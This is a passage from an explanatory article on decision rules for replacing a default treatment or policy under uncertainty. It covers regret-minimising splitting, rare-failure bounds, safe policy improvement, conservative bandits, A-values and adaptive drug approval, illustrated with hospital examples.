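Even someone who cares only about plain regret has a reason to split people between the two methods if more data would not reveal which is better. Manski proves that, when knowledge of how people respond is incomplete and neither treatment is clearly worse, the minimax-regret choice generally gives each treatment to part of the population. In his example, a deadly disease has two possible treatments, only one of which works. If doctors give everyone the same treatment, everyone may die, while splitting guarantees that some survive.

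Suppose the hospital's evidence comes from another country, and even a perfect trial there would show only that the effect at home lies between 1 case worse and 3 cases better. Keeping the old check risks a regret of up to 3, and adopting the new one everywhere risks a regret of up to 1. If the hospital adopts the new check for three-quarters of its patients, its regret is at most 0.75, whichever end of the range turns out to be true.

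Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, combine this problem with sampling error. They assume that the effect in the trial population differs from the effect in the population of interest by at most a known amount. The best rule has the same form as before, but with 1.23 replaced by a smaller number that shrinks as the possible difference grows. If that number were 0.6, the hospital would adopt the new check for 81% of patients instead of 95%. Under plain mean regret, splitting is optimal only if the possible difference is large enough relative to the standard error.

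### When splitting is impossible or unfair

Some choices cannot be divided. A road has one legal speed limit, and a laboratory with a single analyser cannot run half of it on new software. Other choices can be divided, but one person's treatment affects someone else's result. Manski and Tetenov assume that this doesn't happen, but it does with vaccines, since a vaccinated person also protects others, and it may happen in a hospital whose nurses move between wards and confuse the two checks. Running two systems also means paying for training and maintenance twice, which may cost more than a 5% hedge is worth.

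Splitting can also seem unfair, because patients with the same condition get different care for no medical reason. A lottery gives them equal chances beforehand, but some will still get the worse method. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, considers that a society may prefer equal treatment for its own sake. If so, a committee has to weigh that preference against the protection splitting offers from giving everyone the worse method. He also describes splitting successive groups of patients, so that results from earlier groups inform later decisions.

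Fairness can argue for splitting as well. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025), in *Leave No One Undermined*, use a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. Mentoring improved the job prospects of those from poorer backgrounds and worsened the prospects of the others, possibly because it displaced more useful support from their families. The programme could simply mentor the first group, but it might be illegal or unfair to select by background, or too expensive to measure background accurately. The remaining options are to mentor everyone, no one or a random share:

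| Share mentored | Regret, poorer backgrounds | Regret, other backgrounds | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

If only the mean matters, the programme should mentor everyone. If the planner squares each group's regret before averaging, the best share to mentor is 88%, and if she cubes it, 82%. The calculation leaves out sampling error, so the reason to split is that a uniform policy puts the whole loss on one group. Whether splitting is fairer is open to dispute. With an 88% share, 12% of the poorer adolescents miss a programme that would have helped them, and the other adolescents, as a group, still lose most of what they would lose if everyone were mentored.

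### Percentiles of patients' outcomes

The percentiles so far describe how results vary by chance across trials. A committee might instead care about a percentile of the patients, such as the outcome of the worst-off tenth. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) derives the minimax-regret rules for this goal when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. In the version revised in January 2026, these rules do not depend on the data.

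If the trial measures both treatments, every rule, including one that ignores the trial, has the same worst-case regret, the maximum possible. If the default's percentile is already known, the best rule depends only on that percentile. Suppose the worst-off tenth of patients on the default score up to 0.7. Keeping the default can forgo at most 0.3, and adopting the challenger can lose as much as 0.7, so the committee should never switch. If those patients score up to only 0.3, always switching is optimal.

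A percentile can jump even when the distribution of scores barely changes. In one of the paper's examples, 98.5% of untreated patients score 0 and the rest score 1, so the 99th percentile is 1. Every treated patient scores 0. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, 99.25% of patients score 0 and the 99th percentile drops to 0, but the mean changes by less than 0.01. No trial of a fixed size can rule out every difference that small.

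This result allows for every possible distribution of outcomes, including ones designed to exploit such jumps. A committee that wants to protect its worst-off patients therefore needs to know something about how outcomes vary before trial data can help. Guggenberger and colleagues say it would be interesting to study normally distributed outcomes, which would need different methods of proof.

### Rare catastrophic failures

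Some of the worst losses may never appear in a trial. Suppose a hospital knows from long-term records that its infusion pumps give a fatal overdose once in 100,000 uses. A new pump has run 10,000 times without one.

If a failure has probability p on each use, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For the new pump, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the old pump's rate.

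Meanwhile, the new pump may look excellent on average. Suppose the old pump makes 40 minor errors per 10,000 uses, and the new one made 20 in its 10,000. The improvement is 20, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the pump passes any test in the previous sections. If the hospital counts a fatal overdose as 100 minor errors, the value of switching depends on a rate that the trial says little about:

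| New pump's true rate of fatal overdoses | Chance of none in 10,000 uses | Net gain from switching, in minor errors per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | +20 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 74% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | −70 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | −270 |

A pump ten times as deadly as the old one would cause no deaths in more than a third of such trials.

A stricter cut-off does not solve this. The trial contained no fatal errors, so the improvement of 20 and its standard error both come from minor ones. The hospital could raise its cut-off to 4 standard errors and still adopt the pump. Partial adoption does not solve it either, because the splitting formula would put the new pump in more than 99.99% of uses.

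A separate requirement for fatal overdoses is more relevant, but it takes a lot of data to meet. To bring the upper bound down to the old pump's rate, the hospital would need 300,000 uses without a fatal overdose. A new pump exactly as safe as the old one would manage that only 5% of the time. Ruling out twice the old rate is more realistic. Six fatal overdoses in 600,000 uses, which is the old pump's rate, would put the upper bound just under 2 in 100,000.

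Treating the upper bound as the pump's actual failure rate is also risky. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose the pump has two parts, each used 10,000 times without a failure, so each has a bound of 3 in 10,000. Adding the bounds gives 6 in 10,000, but if the combined rate were that high, there would be only a 0.25% chance of seeing no failures in either part. The bound on the combined rate is still 3 in 10,000. The hospital would also be comparing a pessimistic figure for the new pump with a best estimate for the old one, so it would tend to reject new pumps simply for being new.

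Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, make a similar criticism and conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They recommend a Bayesian prior that includes whatever people already know, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. Two standard priors of that kind put the new pump's expected rate at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, and under either the hospital should keep the old pump. But suppose records of similar pumps suggest a rate of about 2 in 100,000, give or take about the same amount. After 10,000 clean uses, the expected rate falls only slightly, to 1.7 in 100,000, and switching has a net gain equivalent to avoiding about 13 minor errors per 10,000 uses. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from the earlier pumps, so the hospital should ask how closely the new one resembles them.

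## Learned policies that fall back on the default

The challengers so far had all been tested in trials, but a challenger can also be a rule that an algorithm derives from records of the default in use. Suppose doctors at the hospital have long chosen between two drugs, A and B, for a common infection, and an algorithm searches their records for a better way to choose. Researchers use the word *policy* for a rule that sets how often to take each action in each situation. The doctors' habits are the default policy, and the algorithm's proposal is the challenger. No patient has been treated under the challenger, so the estimate X has to come from what happened under the default.

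### Estimating the value of an untried policy

The usual way to evaluate a learned policy from old records is *importance sampling*, which reweights the records to match how often the new policy would choose each treatment. Suppose the doctors give A to 20% of patients and B to 80%, and the learned policy would give A to 60% and B to 40%. Patients on A would be three times as common under the new policy and patients on B half as common, so the analyst counts each A record three times and each B record as half a record. If A cures 50% of patients and B cures 40%, the default cures 42% and the new policy would cure 46%. The weighted cure rate in the records also equals 46% on average.

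This works only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. If the doctors tended to give A to sicker patients and nobody recorded how sick the patients were, the estimate will be wrong however many records there are.

Reweighting also adds noise. In the example, the hospital needs about three times as many records as a direct trial of the new policy would need patients to get the same standard error. The noise grows quickly when a policy makes several decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. With ten such choices per patient, some records would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and roughly a thousand records would provide as much information as one patient in a direct trial.

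### One verdict on the whole policy

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn these estimates into a burden-of-proof rule:

1. The analyst puts a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. She searches the training set for the policy with the highest estimated value among those that seem likely to pass the test.
3. She computes a lower confidence bound on that policy's value from the test set.
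4. If the bound is above a required level, such as the value of the default, the hospital adopts the policy. Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the default stays.

The split guards against overfitting, as in cross-validation. Without it, the analyst would in effect test every policy in her search. With only two bad policies and a 5% level, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. If the hospital repeats the whole procedure k times, the chance of ever adopting a bad policy can reach k times 5%, as Thomas (2017) points out in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*.

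The search can also stay close to the default by considering only mixtures of the default and a new policy. This makes the evidence much less noisy. A half-and-half mixture in the example would give A to 40% of patients, with weights of 2 and 0.75 instead of 3 and 0.5. Over ten decisions, it would take about nine records to provide as much evidence as one patient in a direct trial, compared with about a thousand for the full change.

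Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the lower bound. The first assumes almost nothing about the data, the second assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, and the third estimates the average's spread by drawing repeated samples from the records. They tried all three on simulated data with a long upper tail, as weighted records often have, and allowed a 5% error rate. The first bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, from 20 to 2,000. Like the Hoeffding bound in the handwritten-digit experiment, it is so cautious that it will block good policies.

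Cho, Pop and colleagues (*CSPI-MT*, 2024) measured how many good policies such a bound blocks. They studied policies that treat everyone whose score, such as age or predicted benefit, is above a threshold. In two simulations and a dataset from a French job-counselling experiment, at least half of the candidate thresholds were better than the default, but a version of the 2015 method with the most cautious kind of bound never switched away from the default. By the formula they used, even the best policy in the first simulation would typically need more than 100,000 test records to pass.

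The version that assumes the average is normally distributed did lead to some switches, but at the 5% level, a new policy passed Cho and colleagues' test more than twice as often in the two simulations and about 50% more often on the French data. Their method predicts each person's outcome by regression and applies the weights only to the prediction errors, which makes the standard error smaller. One variant also tests several thresholds together and corrects for their number. The hospital could therefore miss fewer improvements without accepting a higher chance of a wrong switch.

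In a third simulation, the treatment was slightly harmful and the default was to treat nobody, so any change made things worse. Adopting the threshold with the best estimate, without a test, led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. All the methods that used a test stayed within their error limits. The 80% figure counts mistakes regardless of size, and the largest possible loss from a switch was 0.25 per person, half the largest possible gain in the first simulation.

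### Deferring case by case

A learned policy may have strong support for some patients and very little for others, and accepting or rejecting it as a whole ignores the difference. Suppose it changes the treatment of two equally large groups. In the first, the estimated gain is 2 with a standard error of 0.5. In the second, it is 0.5 with a standard error of 3. The overall estimated gain is 1.25 with a standard error of 1.52, so the policy fails the 5% test. The first group then stays on the default, even though its estimated gain is four standard errors above zero.

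Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose an algorithm, SPIBB, that falls back on the default separately for each pair of situation and action. If a pair appears in the records fewer than a set number of times, the new policy takes that action in that situation as often as the default did. In each situation, it gives the remaining probability to the action with the best estimate among those with enough records.

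The following example puts counts to one of theirs. The hospital has records of 200 patients with the same symptoms, who received one of four treatments, and it sets the minimum at 50 records:

| Treatment | Records | Estimated benefit | Default | SPIBB | SPIBB, looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 80 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 60 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
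| D | 40 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Treatment D looks best, but it has only 40 records, so the policy keeps it at the doctors' rate of 20%. Treatment A also has too few records and stays at 10%. The other 70% of patients get C, the better of the two treatments with enough records. This raises the estimated average benefit from 2.6 to 3.0. The looser variant may use a rarely recorded treatment less often than the default did, but never more often. It drops A, which raises the estimate to 3.2. A hospital that followed the best estimates alone would give everyone D.

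In effect, the cut-off t is zero for treatments with at least 50 records and infinite for the rest. The record count replaces the standard error, and the size of the estimated gain does not matter. A treatment with 49 records gains no patients however large its estimated advantage, while one with 51 can gain them with a tiny advantage.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the default by no more than an allowance that shrinks with the square root of the minimum number of records required for each combination of situation and action. The allowance is too large to be useful in practice. One of their test problems has 25 situations and four actions, and rewards lose 5% of their value with each step of delay. By their formula, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the new policy is worse by no more than a tenth of the maximum possible value would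 need a minimum of about 33 million records for each combination, before any credit for the estimated improvement. Their experiments used minimums such as 10 and 20, so the evidence for the method's safety comes from the experiments.

In that test problem, a program must cross a five-by-five grid, and its moves go astray a quarter of the time. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets and measured each method's average result and its average over the worst 1% of runs. Choosing the actions with the best estimated results improved on the default on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even with large datasets. The default took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learned policy chose them when those few results were lucky. SPIBB's looser variant was among the best on average and stayed above the default in the worst 1% of runs.

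SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the default is. On randomly generated problems with a poor default, following the best estimates did better than SPIBB on small datasets, both on average and in the worst runs. When the default was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were reasonably safe in the worst 1% of runs. A hospital that doubts its old routine therefore has less reason to copy it where records are scarce.

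#### An error budget in place of a minimum count

A hard minimum on the amount of data either freezes a treatment's share or leaves it free. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces that minimum with an error budget for each situation. Changing a treatment's share uses up budget equal to the size of the change times the uncertainty about that treatment, and the changes together must stay within the budget.

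Suppose the uncertainty for each of the four treatments above is 1 divided by the square root of its number of records, and the budget is 0.1. The best policy then drops A, cuts B from 40% to 17%, leaves C at 30% and raises D from 20% to 53%. With four times as many records of each treatment, D's share would rise to 89%, so adoption grows gradually with the evidence, as it does under the splitting rule in the previous section.

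On random problems with a strong default, the soft version of SPIBB did better than the original both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Two less cautious methods had higher averages but did much worse in their worst runs. The soft version's proven guarantee is weaker than the original's, so here too the support comes mainly from experiments.

Both methods require knowing how often the default takes each action, but a hospital may have no written rule. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate these frequencies from the records. They prove that the error this adds shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded histories, and they report little loss of performance in experiments.

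### Deferring where good policies disagree

A small count is one sign that the data cannot settle a case, and another is that policies with nearly equal estimates recommend different treatments. The algorithm in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relies on the second sign. It uses half of the training data to find the policy with the best estimate and others that are almost as good. For each of the others, it considers a policy that abstains wherever that one disagrees with the best. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among these abstaining policies.

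The algorithm scores each abstention as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, abstaining scores higher than choosing the better treatment wherever their results differ by less than 0.1. The default decides the cases on which the policy abstains, and the combined policy must still pass a lower-bound test on separate data. The analyst tries several bonuses, from smallest to largest, and adopts the first policy that passes, so she moves to policies that abstain more often only when those that abstain less often fail.

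Sawarni and colleagues compared this abstaining learner with two versions of the 2015 method and a simpler rival on simulated datasets of 200 to 5,000 records. The simpler rival picks the policy with the best estimate and applies the same kind of test to it. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler rival did better. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining learner switched to a better policy most often and had the largest average gain. It adopted a worse policy in no more than 5% of runs.

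The simpler rival probably led with few records because the abstaining learner used a more elaborate search. The abstaining learner tried five bonuses, so each test had to meet a 1% level instead of 5%, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.33. It also split its training data in two. The rival's lead is not evidence for the empirical success rule, because the rival also had to pass the test. The sample size at which the abstaining learner overtakes the rival would differ with other data, since only two of the five recorded characteristics in these simulations affected who benefited.

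### Experimenting within a budget

All of these methods learn from records collected under the default. If doctors almost never prescribe a treatment, the hospital will have little data on it no matter how long it waits, and the rules above will keep the treatment rare. The hospital could instead try the treatment on a few patients and limit the total loss.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this approach. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, someone chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the result of the option chosen. Their example is a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. If the default earns μ₀ per visitor on average and the tolerated loss is a fraction α, expected revenue after t visitors must be at least

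(1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per visitor and α is 10%. The company must average at least 0.45, so each visitor who sees the default adds 0.05 to a budget. The company knows nothing about a new version at first, so it assumes the version may earn nothing and reduce the budget by 0.45. After nine visitors see the default, the budget is large enough for one trial, and the tenth visitor can see the new version. As results come in, the pessimistic estimate for a good version rises. Once it passes 0.45, showing that version no longer reduces the budget.

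The algorithm of Wu and colleagues proposes the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which favours options that are either good or little known. It uses that option if the budget would stay above zero on pessimistic estimates, and otherwise uses the default. With m new options and n visitors, they prove that, with high probability, total regret is at most a constant times

√(n × m × L) + m × L/(α × μ₀),

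where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual cost of learning which option is best, and it grows with the square root of the number of visitors. The second is the price of caution. It doubles if the company halves its tolerated loss, but it hardly grows with n, so its share of the regret per visitor fades. Leaving out constants, the two terms are equal when n = m × L/(α × μ₀)². Cutting the tolerated loss from 10% to 1% therefore means that about a hundred times as many visitors must pass before learning costs more than caution.

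A simpler plan is to use the default alone until the company has saved enough to cover any likely loss, and then to experiment freely. Its guarantee is much worse because caution multiplies the entire loss from learning by about 1/(α × μ₀), which is 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that no method that respects the limit can do much better than theirs in the worst case. In their simulation with a 10% limit, their method eventually performed almost as well as one with no limit.

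A non-inferiority margin limits how much worse a permanent replacement may be, while α limits the average loss during learning, so a bad option can be tried without any evidence in its favour. That suits a company that cares about its total revenue. In a hospital, the patients who try a harmful treatment bear the loss, and good results for other patients don't compensate them. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to defaults that choose differently for each case, but the limit still applies to the total loss across cases.

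The method also assumes that returning to the default rebuilds the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that this can fail when actions have lasting effects. For example, if a new antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria, a hospital can return to the old drug and still get worse results than it did before the switch.

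## Collecting more evidence before deciding

A hospital that must decide using only the data it already has can either adopt the challenger or keep the default. Often it could also run another trial first. In that case, an estimate that falls short of the cut-off is not a reason to keep the default permanently.

### Sequential tests and abstention

Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan in which an investigator keeps adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand what risk of each wrong decision to accept.

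Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of adopting a new check that is no better than the old one, and a 20% chance of missing one that catches 2 more cases per 10,000. After each batch of patients, the analyst calculates how many times more likely the results are if the new check catches 2 more cases per 10,000 than if it is no better. If this ratio reaches 16 (0.80/0.05), she adopts the new check. If it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95), she keeps the old one. Otherwise she collects another batch. By Wald's approximations, she needs on average about 43% as many patients as a fixed trial with the same error rates if the checks are equally good, and about 62% as many if the new one catches 2 more cases per 10,000. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average in either case.

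The two boundaries depend only on the error rates, so the analyst would use the same ones whether an extra patient cost a dollar or a thousand. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, assigned a loss to not deciding, for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an item. Suppose a misread postcode costs a post office $1 and passing the letter to a clerk costs 10 cents. The office should then pass on every letter that the machine has more than a 10% chance of misreading. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule that one should abstain when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining.

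### A second trial at a price

Epanomeritakis and Viviano combine the two ideas. In their model, abstaining means running one follow-up study, which costs c in the same units as the true effect. The hospital's regret is then the loss from a wrong final decision, plus c if it ran the follow-up. They prove that the rule with the smallest worst-case mean regret has this form:

1. If the first estimate is at least τ standard errors above zero, adopt the challenger.
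2. If it is at least τ standard errors below zero, keep the default.
3. If it lies in between, run the follow-up, combine the two estimates with more weight on the more precise one, and adopt the challenger if the result is above zero.

The cut-off τ depends on the cost of the follow-up relative to the first standard error and on the precision of the follow-up relative to the first study. If an equally precise follow-up costs 0.05 standard errors, τ is 0.56. If it costs 0.025, τ is 0.88. Once the cost exceeds about 0.2 standard errors, τ is zero, which gives the empirical success rule.

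A cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is right only if running an equally precise follow-up trial is as bad as losing 0.0015 standard errors, which for the hospital means one missed case per 6.7 million patients. Even then, the rule differs from a 2.5% test, because an estimate of 1.2 standard errors would lead to a second trial, and the hospital would drop the new check without a second trial only if the estimate were below −1.96.

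The rule treats the default and the challenger alike. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also extend it to include a harm weight K, which gives separate cut-offs for adopting the challenger, for keeping the default and for the combined estimate. When testing can take several rounds, the cut-off falls as fewer rounds remain.

### The A-value

Researchers often don't know what a follow-up would cost the people who use their results. Epanomeritakis and Viviano therefore suggest that researchers report the *A-value* (short for abstention value), the cost above which further testing is no longer worthwhile. Readers should test further if a follow-up would cost them less than the A-value, and decide now if it would cost more.

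For a given standard error, the A-value depends on the estimate only through its two-sided p-value. This is the chance that a new check exactly as good as the old one would give an estimate at least as far from zero, in either direction. With an equally precise follow-up, the figures are:

| First estimate, in standard errors | Two-sided p-value | A-value, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
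| 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| 1.645 | 0.10 | 0.0038 |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |

The hospital's estimate was 1.2 with a standard error of 1, so its A-value is 0.012 cases per 10,000 patients. The figure is small because a second trial helps only if it reverses a wrong decision. In the worst case for the hospital, the new check is equally likely beforehand to be 0.53 cases better or 0.53 worse. After an estimate of 1.2, the chance that it is worse has dropped to 22%. If it is worse, a second trial has a 25% chance of pulling the combined estimate below zero and correcting the mistake. If it is better, a second trial has a 4.2% chance of wrongly reversing the decision. The average gain is

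0.53 × (0.22 × 0.25 − 0.78 × 0.042) = 0.012.

If the hospital will use the chosen check on 2 million patients, this comes to 2.4 cases. If it would pay $100,000 to prevent one missed case, the second trial is worth up to $240,000, or $1.20 for each of its 200,000 patients. A follow-up that settled the question completely would be worth about nine times as much.

For a fixed p-value, the A-value is proportional to the standard error. If a trial with 50,000 patients had also given an estimate 1.2 standard errors above zero, its A-value would be 0.024, and with 800,000 patients it would be 0.006. All three trials would have the same p-value, but the effects that remain in doubt are smaller in a larger trial, so a mistake does less harm.

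### Forty-two cash-transfer programmes

Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the A-value to 42 trials of programmes that give poor households unconditional cash, taken from a 2024 meta-analysis by Tommaso Crosta and colleagues. The outcome is the rise in a household's monthly consumption for every $100 transferred. To convert A-values into dollars, Epanomeritakis and Viviano assumed a $10 million rollout that gives $1,000 to each of 10,000 households and raises their consumption for a year.

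The median break-even cost of an equally precise follow-up was about $3,500, and the mean was about $310,000. Almost no trial would be cheap enough to be worth running for most programmes, but even an expensive one would be worthwhile for a few. A follow-up costing $500,000 would be worth running under the rule for three programmes, in Nepal, Kenya and Ghana. Varying the rollout from $5 million to $20 million and the follow-up cost from $250,000 to $1 million gave between two and seven programmes.

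Neither the p-value nor the standard error alone would pick out the same programmes:

| Programme | Two-sided p-value | Standard error | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.92 | 37.3 | $6.8 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.28 | 10.6 | $198,000 |
| Mexico (one of two) | 0.99 | 0.4 | $105,000 |
| Kenya (one of seven) | 0.38 | 1.0 | $30,000 |
| Rwanda | 0.006 | 11.1 | $1,300 |

The Rwandan estimate was very imprecise but so far above zero that a second trial would be unlikely to change the decision. The Mexican trial gave no indication of whether the effect was positive or negative, but it was precise enough to show that the effect was small either way.

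The figure for Nepal is hard to accept. The rule assumes that effects of at least 0.76 standard errors are possible in both directions. For Nepal, this means yearly household consumption could rise or fall by $340 for every $100 received. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also fitted a prior to all 42 programmes, with a mean effect of about $3 a month and a standard deviation of about $2. Under that prior, the Nepalese trial counts for only 0.3% of the best estimate, so repeating such an imprecise trial would be worth almost nothing. They see the two methods as complementary, since a prior drawn from other countries may mislead. Here the prior's answer seems closer to the truth, and a funder who wanted to learn about Nepal would need a much larger trial.

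The main analysis also counts only the households' gains, not the cost of the transfers. This makes most of the decisions look easy, since money usually raises consumption. Subtracting administrative costs of 24% moved many estimates closer to zero and raised the median break-even cost to about $15,700, but the number of programmes worth a $500,000 follow-up stayed at three.

In a second application, Epanomeritakis and Viviano divided 19,285 patients from a trial of aspirin after stroke into eight groups by age and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on survival included zero in every group, so a conventional test would not support aspirin for any of them. They considered a $42 million follow-up trial of 1,000 patients and assumed 100,000 future patients in each group. Their rule recommends aspirin at once for three groups and more testing for the other five. The break-even cost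 ranged from $0.4 million for men aged 71 to 80 to almost $2 billion for women over 80. They analyzed each group separately, although aspirin's effect on men in their seventies is some evidence about its effect on women in their eighties.

### What waiting costs

The cost c in this model doesn't depend on the true effect, so it leaves out the benefits people lose while waiting for a better method. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider this omission reasonable when the delay is short compared with the time the policy will be in use. How short the delay must be depends on the first estimate.

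Suppose the second trial takes up a fraction f of the period in which the hospital will use its chosen check, and the hospital uses the old check in the meantime. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that it considered every effect size equally likely before the first trial. Its best guess at the effect is then X, so adopting now is worth X cases per 10,000 on average. Waiting is worth

(1 − f) × (X + G),

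where G is the average gain from being able to correct a mistake. At X = 1.2, G is 0.013, almost the same as the A-value. Even if the trial itself were free, waiting would pay only if f were less than G/(X + G). For a check with ten years of use ahead of it, that gives:

| First estimate X (standard error 1) | Gain from a second trial, G | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.157 | 3.4 years |
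| 0.6 | 0.078 | 14 months |
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 4.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.013 | 39 days |
| 1.645 | 0.0024 | 5 days |

The hospital could hardly enrol another 200,000 patients in 39 days, so it should adopt the new check now. After an estimate of −1.2, it would use the old check anyway, so a second trial would delay nothing. Delay therefore lowers the cut-off for adopting the challenger but barely affects the cut-off for rejecting it.

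This conclusion depends on weighing both errors equally. A hospital with a harm weight of about 22 would be indifferent between the two checks at X = 1.2, so it would expect to lose nothing by waiting. Under the same beliefs, a second trial would be worth about 0.9 cases per 10,000 to this hospital, some 70 times as much as to a hospital that weighs both errors equally. If the trial took two of the ten years, it would still be worth about 0.75 cases per 10,000. A cautious hospital thus has a strong reason to test the new check further rather than refuse it outright.

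Waiting for more evidence has a downside only because the hospital keeps using the old check in the meantime. The hospital already knows the old check's record, so it learns only from patients on the new one. If it used the new check everywhere and kept recording results, it would collect the same data without delaying the change, and it could switch back if the results were bad. This argument fails where switching back is expensive or the harm is permanent.

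### Widening use as evidence accrues

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, proposes letting the use of a new drug grow or shrink as evidence comes in. The FDA currently limits a drug to the tiny share of patients in trials until it decides, then allows unlimited use or none. If the FDA wrongly approves a drug, later monitoring may reveal the mistake, but a wrongful refusal is often permanent.

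His rule extends the reason for splitting people between two methods when the data cannot settle which is better. Let a be the known average result of the standard treatment, and suppose the evidence so far shows only that the new drug's average lies between L and U. The share of patients who should get the new drug is

(U − a)/(U − L).

In his example, patients with a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the standard treatment. They would live 4.3 years on the new drug, but nobody knows this at first. A new group of patients needs treatment each year, and doctors follow the earlier groups as time passes:

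| Year | Possible average survival on the new drug, in years | Share given the new drug | Largest possible mean regret, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

The share dips in year 1 even though only 10% of patients on the new drug have died, compared with 20% on the standard treatment. Those deaths rule out the best possible result, and the doctors' bounds for later years don't reflect the drug's promising start.

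Over the first five groups, patients gain about 48% of the extra survival that immediate adoption would have given them. If the drug had killed everyone who took it within a year, the first group would have lost 1.05 years of life on average, compared with 3.5 years under immediate adoption.

Manski's rule minimizes the maximum regret for each group of patients, given the information available at the time. It does not sacrifice early patients' interests for the benefit of later ones, and Manski leaves open which rule would be best for all groups together. He also assumes groups so large that random error is negligible. In a small population, treating current patients well can conflict with learning how to treat future ones.

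Manski suggests that the FDA issue limited-term sales licences during the last phase of trials. Each licence would cap the quantity a company could sell, and the agency, advised by an expert board, would revise the cap as results came in. The trials would run longer than they do now, so that researchers could measure survival or heart attacks rather than stand-ins such as cholesterol. The FDA would then make a final decision.

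The cap falls short of the rule because the extra data would be less informative than data from a randomised trial. Doctors, insurers and prices would determine who got the drug, so the patients who took it might differ from those who didn't. Use could also stay well below the cap. A writer on the blog Healthcare Economist expects insurers to wait for full approval, which could be many years away, and adds that longer trials would make drug development even more expensive.

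The same writer's objection, that the FDA should neither limit a drug that works nor allow any sales of one that may be harmful, assumes that the agency already knows which kind it has. A more serious concern is that the agency might struggle to take back access it had allowed. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, discuss drugs that the FDA approved early on condition of further testing. They report that, of 46 cancer uses that later won final approval, nine lacked statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature. They also cite theoretical work in which companies delay reporting bad results to put off a withdrawal. If the FDA found it hard to lower a cap on sales, early access would amount to a weak burden of proof.

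Manski did not address how his scheme would affect the development of new drugs. In the model of Xu and colleagues, early sales help pay for the final trial and build later demand. The regulator doesn't know how much that trial will cost the company, and it may offer partial approval even to a drug with poor prospects if the company would otherwise not test it. Their calibration suggests that partial approval and more lenient final standards could together be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to society. Manski sets the share of patients who receive a new drug to limit regret given the evidence, while the regulator in Xu and colleagues' model also uses that share to fund more evidence, and patients who take the unproven drug bear part of the cost.

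## Repeated switches and many challengers

The cut-offs in the earlier tables assume one challenger and one decision. But a hospital may compare several new checks at once, or consider a new one every year, and the same cut-off can then lead to much larger losses.

### The best of ten

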